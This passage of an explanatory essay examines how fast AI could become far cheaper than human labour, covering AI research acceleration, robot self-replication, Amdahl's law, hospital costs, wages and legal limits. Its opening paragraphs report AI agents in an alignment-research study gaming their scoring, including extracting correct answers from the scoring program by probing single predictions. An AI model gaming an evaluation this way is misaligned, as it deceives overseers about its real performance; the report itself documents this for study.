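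People did a little of the agents' work by giving each one a different, deliberately vague direction, such as reweighting the training data. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas, but Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that they still scored almost three times as high as the human researchers.

The agents also gamed the scoring in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. On mathematics problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, ignoring the teacher. On programming problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Some extracted correct answers from the scoring program by changing their prediction on only one question and checking whether the score went up. Others trained many copies of a model from different random starting points and kept whichever scored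 best. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was very tight, at around ten in hundreds of hours of work.

Anthropic disqualified the gamed entries it found, and used conversation data for the main contest because it was harder to game. Trying the methods on new data is a fairer test. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, which was still twice the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on programming. When Anthropic tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a full-sized commercial model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

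That last result supports the objection about computing. The agents could try so many ideas because they worked with tiny models, which took less than two hours to train. If ideas from small models often fail on large ones, a company will need many expensive tests to find the ones that work. Wen and colleagues tried only one method, though, and suspect that they applied it badly.

Anthropic chose the problem because it has a single, objective score, which most research lacks. Progress has been very fast where such a score exists. In a standard test, Anthropic asks each new model to speed up the program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

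### Is AI research really speeding up?

Experiments show what agents can do, but not how much they speed up a company. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind these figures, and people still supervised the work.

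METR estimates that Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. They measured progress with an index that combines many tests. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

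The result depends on how METR analyses the data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, but was much more tentative in attributing about 80% of the current speed-up to AI.

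METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. That is the most direct reply to O'Shei's objection, but outsiders can't check it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that this included the analysis of bottlenecks.

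In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. It attributed the unusually high score of Gemini 4 Argon to more computing and organisational investment. But in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The October report is better evidence of the lab's pace up to that point because it contains measurements. The interview may reflect later gains, or a looser idea of what counts as help.

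The two companies' figures are compatible if Anthropic has automated more of its research. They are also consistent with a more modest speed-up across the industry, such as METR's 1.4. Neither company measured how fast the cost of a fixed piece of work is falling, which matters most here.

Gundlach and colleagues' figures imply that software makes AI 3.2 times cheaper a year and hardware makes it 1.43 times cheaper. If software progress went twice as fast, it would make AI about 10 times cheaper a year. With hardware progress at the same pace as before, a rough calculation has costs falling nearly 15-fold a year, so a thousandfold advantage would take 2.6 years instead of four and a half. This assumes only a single, lasting speed-up. With r above 1 and enough computing for experiments, it would take even less time.

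### Why factories would follow more slowly

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, argues that physical production would speed up later than software and more slowly at first. Machines will probably automate office and research work first, because it is less varied, leaves more records to learn from and happens entirely on computers. Forethought also thinks robot technology improves more slowly, with its efficiency doubling every one to four years, compared with a year or less for AI software. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as training ends, whereas building millions of robots takes years.

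The first gains might not need robots. AI systems could direct human workers through cameras and earpieces, and Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Workers would become about twice as productive, better-run firms would multiply output by another three, and office workers switching to manual jobs would double it again. Because these teams would still include humans, this stage could make production much cheaper without bringing machine teams any closer to matching human teams at physical work.

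The next stage is robots that build robots. The world's robot population most recently took six years to double. Forethought estimates that with today's physical technology and plenty of AI to run it, the first doubling would take about a year.

It gets this doubling time of about a year in two ways. US manufacturers produced about $1 of value in 2022 for every $2 of factories and machines they owned, which implies that the equipment could reproduce itself in two years, or in one if AI ran it much better. The second method assumes a $100,000 robot that does the work of six people who each earn $40,000 a year. The robot would pay for itself in five months, but building new factories in a hurry would be expensive, which raises the doubling time to about a year.

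Production would then accelerate as robots became cheaper to make. Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before their cost halves and their growth rate doubles. For the economy as a whole, it takes about three doublings. With three doublings per halving and an initial doubling time of one year, the first halving of cost would take three years, the next 18 months and the one after that nine months. Ten halvings would take about six years in total and cut the cost about a thousandfold.

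But a thousandfold fall in cost takes ten halvings, and at three doublings each that is 30 doublings, or about a billion robots for every one at the start. At the fastest rate Forethought considers likely, the cost would halve with every doubling, and a thousandfold fall would take only two years and a thousand times as many robots. Software can become a thousand times cheaper on existing chips, while robots that got cheaper only through manufacturing experience would need vast amounts of metal, energy and land. Forethought thinks much smaller machines could eventually double in number in days or weeks, as some insects do, but nobody has yet built a machine that can reproduce itself and also make everything else an economy needs.

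## What could keep the advantage below a thousandfold?

Machine labour can become 1,000 times cheaper than human labour without making the whole job 1,000 times cheaper, because most jobs also use materials, equipment and buildings. If labour is 60% of a job's cost and machines do it for a thousandth of the price, the job becomes only about 2.5 times cheaper. Even where machines could cut a job's cost a thousandfold, sellers may keep most of the savings, or the law may stop machines from doing the job.

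### Costs other than labour

Suppose labour makes up a share s of a job's cost and becomes k times cheaper, while the other costs stay the same. Then:

cost ratio for the whole job = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up. With s at 60%, making labour ten times cheaper gives a ratio of 2.2, and making it 1,000 times cheaper gives 2.5. Making it free would add almost nothing. For the whole job to become 1,000 times cheaper, the costs that don't fall must be less than 0.1% of the original total. Checking the work is one such cost. Slow experiments limit AI research similarly.

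Hospitals are far from meeting that condition. HAP's *By the Numbers* reports that US hospitals spend 60% of their money on their workforce, 18% on supplies, 9% on drugs and 13% on everything else. These figures come from an industry body, and the American Hospital Association's *Costs of Caring* (2026) notes that labour includes services bought from outside firms. Medicare, the US government's insurance programme for older people, uses narrower categories. Wages, benefits and contract staff make up 51% of operating costs in its weights, as listed in BNN's *FFY 2026 IPPS Final Rules*, so free labour would only halve those costs.

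The table shows the highest ratio a hospital could reach if one kind of cost stayed at its present level and everything else were free.

| Cost that doesn't fall | Share of hospital costs | Highest possible cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except labour | 40% | 2.5 |
| Supplies | 18% | 6 |
| Drugs | 9% | 11 |
| Buildings and equipment | 7% | 14 |
| Malpractice insurance | 1% | 100 |

The shares are approximate because their sources define the total differently. The share for buildings and equipment is based on Medicare's payments for hospital stays. DataGen's *Medicare IPPS Final Rule Payment Brief* (2025) gives base rates for 2026 of $6,753 for operating costs and $524 for capital. If those rates matched a hospital's costs, the entire stay would have to cost $7.28 for a thousandfold advantage. An intensive care bed costs $25,000–30,000, according to the American Hospital Association.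 Even if patients used it every day for ten years, the bed alone would cost $7 or $8 a day.

The cost of sitting a mathematics exam, by contrast, is almost all labour. A mathematician needs little besides paper and a desk, and the machine needs neither. Nearly all of the cost can therefore fall as fast as the price of AI. DeepSeek V4 Flash had already reached an advantage of about 11,000-fold at gold-medal standard, before marking costs.

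### Could the other costs fall too?

Machines may also make the materials, energy and equipment cheaper. It takes labour to make a hospital's gloves, beds and scanners, and the plastic and steel in them. Suppose the hospital and every supplier spend 60% of their budgets on labour and 40% on purchases from other suppliers. If only the hospital's labour becomes free, 40% of the original cost remains. If its suppliers' labour is free too, 16% remains, and with free labour at eight stages, including the hospital, less than 0.1% remains. A thousandfold advantage is therefore possible for ordinary manufactured goods, but only if machines take over most of the supply chain, including factories and mines, where robots are far from parity.

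Some prices don't depend on labour. The average launch price of a new drug in the United States was over $370,000 in 2024, according to the American Hospital Association, which describes hospitals as "price-takers" when they buy drugs. The association is arguing for higher payments to its members, but its point about pricing is sound. While a patent keeps rivals out, a company that learns to make its drug for a thousandth of the cost has no need to cut the price. AI could still lower drug prices if it helped other companies find equally effective drugs.

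Land and minerals are a more lasting obstacle. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) separates things people can make more of, such as robots and power plants, from things in fixed supply, such as land, minerals and sunlight. It puts chips in the first group, but not the rare minerals that go into them. In one of its simulations, payments for minerals make up 10% of all income.

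The effect of a fixed input of that size depends on whether producers can use less of it. If every product needs a fixed quantity of minerals, making everything else 1,000 times cheaper makes products only about 10 times cheaper. Korinek and Suh's model instead lets producers replace minerals with other inputs. If mineral prices stayed the same, goods would then become about 500 times cheaper, or 1,000^0.9. But mineral prices would probably rise as output grew, which would cancel part of the gain. In the simulation, the mineral shortage eventually stops growth.

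Machines can also avoid a cost by doing the job differently. In Microsoft's study of diagnosis, for example, a well-chosen question cut one patient's bill by about three-quarters. A consultation by text needs no waiting room, and treating high blood pressure early can prevent a hospital stay. This works best when the client wants information or can accept a substitute. Someone with a burst appendix still needs an operating theatre and sterile instruments.

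### When the score can't go any higher

Several AI systems got full marks at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, so no later system can do better on that exam. The median student scored 16 out of 42, so a perfect score is only 2.6 times as high. To get a thousand times as many marks per dollar as that student, an AI system would therefore have to cost about 1/380 as much. To have the same advantage over a person who also gets full marks, it would have to cost a thousandth as much.

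Diagnostic accuracy also can't exceed 100%. Doctors with reference materials got 36% of Microsoft's cases right, so even a perfect system would be right only 2.8 times as often.

Counting failures instead of successes leaves more room for improvement. A surgeon who succeeds in 99% of operations and a robot that succeeds in 99.999% have nearly the same success rate, but the robot fails a thousandth as often, which would be very valuable to patients.

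If performance can't improve, a buyer can use the advantage to buy more of the same work. A company could order 1,000 market studies for the price of one, but it would probably learn very little from the last few hundred. A hospital can treat only as many broken legs as its patients have. The buyer could instead give the machines harder work, such as problems nobody has solved. The machines may be most useful there, even though such work has no cost ratio.

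### Cheap to run, expensive to buy

A job can cost the seller little and still be expensive for the buyer. Suppose clients want a million audits a year and people charge $500 for each. A machine can do one for 50 cents, but there are only enough chips for 100,000 a year. Since people have to do the other 900,000, the machines' owner can charge $490 and still sell every audit. The machines' advantage over people is then 1,000-fold when measured by the seller's cost, but only 1.02-fold when measured by the price buyers pay. If the seller rents its chips, the chips' owner can raise the rent and take most of the profit.

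Korinek and Suh describe how this situation could end. When machines first become able to do a kind of work, almost no computing power is devoted to it, so each unit earns what the labour it replaces would have earned. These high returns attract investment, and the new chips replace more and more people. As long as people still do some of the work, their wages continue to set the price. Once no people are left in that work, returns fall sharply as investors add chips, until computing power earns no more than any other investment. They warn that this adjustment may take a long time.

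Buyers get most of the savings only if sellers have enough computing power to serve everyone who wants the job done at the lower price, several sellers offer about equally good systems, and buyers can judge quality and switch easily. Companies that host the same open-weight model come close to meeting these conditions. The conditions aren't met when only one company has a system that can do the job, or when customers have spent years connecting a company's agents to their records. Competition among AI companies is also not enough if a single supplier controls the chips they all need.

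Medicare shows how a payment system can separate price from cost. It pays hospitals a set amount for each stay, adjusted for factors such as the patient's illness and local wages. A hospital that cut its costs a thousandfold would keep the difference until Medicare lowered the rate. Medicare reduces each year's rate increase by an allowance for productivity, which is 0.7 percentage points for 2026. At that pace, the allowance would take nearly 1,000 years to reduce the rate a thousandfold, so the government would have to change its method for taxpayers to benefit.

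### What scarce computing does to wages

The cost ratio also depends on human wages, which machines could lower. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) considers an economy in which AI can do all valuable work if it has enough computing power, and the supply of computing power keeps growing. It concludes that wages would settle at or below the cost of the computing power needed to replace the worker, because an employer could use a machine rather than pay more. People would still earn something, because their work frees computing power for other uses.

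Suppose that replacing an hour of a lawyer's work takes 1,000 units of computing for negotiation but only one unit for routine letters. In Restrepo's model, the lawyer specialises in negotiation and earns the price of 1,000 units an hour. Machines write letters 1,000 times more cheaply than the lawyer would, so nobody hires the lawyer to write them. In the negotiations the lawyer still does, machines would cost exactly the same as the lawyer. The large cost advantages would then be mostly in work that people no longer do.

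For some work the ratio could stay below 1 indefinitely. Restrepo distinguishes "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy, from "supplementary" work, which doesn't have to expand for the economy to grow. He suggests that supplementary work might include hospitality, crafts and live performance. Machines would eventually do all the bottleneck work, alone or alongside people. But enough people might want to do supplementary work that their wages would stay below the cost of the computing needed to replace them, even though machines could do the jobs.

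Computing power could be very scarce at first. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10^21 operations per second and a human brain 10^16 to 10^18, so all the computers would match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, in a world of eight billion people. The estimate for computers uses data from 2023, and AI may need far less computing than a brain, as Cotra's estimates suggest. But the gap is so large that a shortage is plausible even if the supply has since grown tenfold.

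The ratio when a job is automated depends on whether machines had lacked chips or a method for doing the work. If the method already exists and chips are scarce, machines take over the job only when computing becomes cheap enough, so the ratio starts at 1 and wages adjust gradually. If chips are plentiful and the method is missing, a breakthrough can raise the ratio from zero to far above 1 almost at once. Restrepo expects wages to fall suddenly in that case, once workers have no other tasks to move to.

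Restrepo seems to disagree with Korinek and Suh about what happens to overall pay. Restrepo argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AI, because workers could otherwise form a community without AI and produce what they used to. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages collapse as machines become able to do everything. The collapse comes shortly before the end of that transition if it takes 20 years, and after about three years if it takes five.

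The difference comes from the starting point. Restrepo compares the AI economy with one in which people worked without computers or any other scarce resource. In Korinek and Suh's model, people start with plenty of machinery that makes their labour more valuable, and their wages fall to what they would earn without it. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails if his separate community has to compete with AI for other scarce resources. Real workers depend on land, energy and equipment, so Korinek and Suh's starting point is more realistic, although Restrepo expects AI to expand the supply of some of these too.

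A forecast of the cost ratio has to specify which wages it uses. If human wages fell by 90%, a ratio of 1,000 would drop to 100 without any change in the machines.

### Weak links in the economy

Even a thousandfold advantage in many jobs might not make the economy much richer. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones as saying that a desktop computer is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, but that people are not 100 million times more productive. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices (tables of numbers) very quickly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

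Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks while the output of all other tasks stayed the same. If the automated tasks account for a share s of the economy's costs, total output is multiplied by:

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for too little of another. At σ = 0.5, the formula gives the same result as Amdahl's law with free labour. Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3, which makes substitution harder. They call the tasks that hold back output "weak links".

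| Tasks with infinite productivity | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of the economy) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Half of all labour (a third of the economy) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Everything except a last 5% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

The second row is Jones and Tonetti's rough stand-in for all work that someone could do remotely at a computer. Their calculation leaves out what the replaced workers do next. If those workers all moved to the remaining tasks and did them as well as the people already there, output would be nearly 1.8 times as high at the preferred value, instead of 1.2 times.

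The last row shows that with 5% of tasks left to people, infinitely productive machines could make the economy about four times or several thousand times larger, depending on σ. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may stay human for decades include running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

They also simulate what happens as machines gradually take over more tasks, including research. If automation continues at its historical pace, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be at a constant growth rate. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, annual growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential task. In reality, some physical limit would stop growth long before that.

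These results rely on estimates by ChatGPT. Jones and Tonetti had it list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over, a step they call "heroic". From its answers, they calculate that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points, which leaves little evidence for their slower forecast.

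Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of this reasoning but expects machines to automate the weak links sooner, and predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. So the dispute is mainly about when machines will be able to do the weak-link tasks, rather than how cheaply they will do the others.

### Laws, liability and the wish for a person

A law can stop people from using a machine without making it less capable or more expensive. Utah's pilot lets an AI system renew some prescriptions but not write new ones, however capable it is. A forecast of parity should therefore consider legal permission separately from capability and cost.

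Some rules allow machines but limit the savings. Suppose the law requires a doctor to approve every treatment plan, and this takes two minutes. At $150 an hour, the approval costs $5, compared with about $30 for the time a doctor spent on each case in Microsoft's study. This mixed team's ratio couldn't rise above 6, however cheap the AI became.

Liability costs can be very large. The National Audit Office's *Department of Health and Social Care accounts 2024-25* reports that, as of March 31, 2025, England's health department and its related bodies expected to owe £60.0 billion for clinical negligence claims built up over many years. Malpractice insurance is about 1% of US hospitals' operating costs, so it would have to become at least ten times cheaper before a thousandfold advantage was possible. Machines that made fewer mistakes could achieve that. But a fault in a widely used program could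 harm patients in thousands of clinics at once, and insurers might charge more to cover that risk.

Some customers will want a person even if a machine does the job equally well. Restrepo counts this preference as extra computing the machine needs, because an AI therapist that is always available, never tires and knows the patient perfectly might make up for not being human. This is convincing for a sick child who needs a diagnosis, because the parents care mostly about the result. It is less convincing for a concert or a funeral, where people are paying partly for the presence of a person.

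Korinek and Suh call work that society reserves for people, such as the work of priests, judges and lawmakers, "nostalgic jobs". They doubt that all of these jobs will stay protected. If AI judges proved much fairer than human ones, leaving cases to people might become hard to justify, and a sufficiently good robot priest might be hard to tell from a human one. Reserving work for people also becomes more expensive as machines improve. In one simulation, a government limits automation to keep wages growing as fast as possible. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually gives up almost all of the output it could have had.
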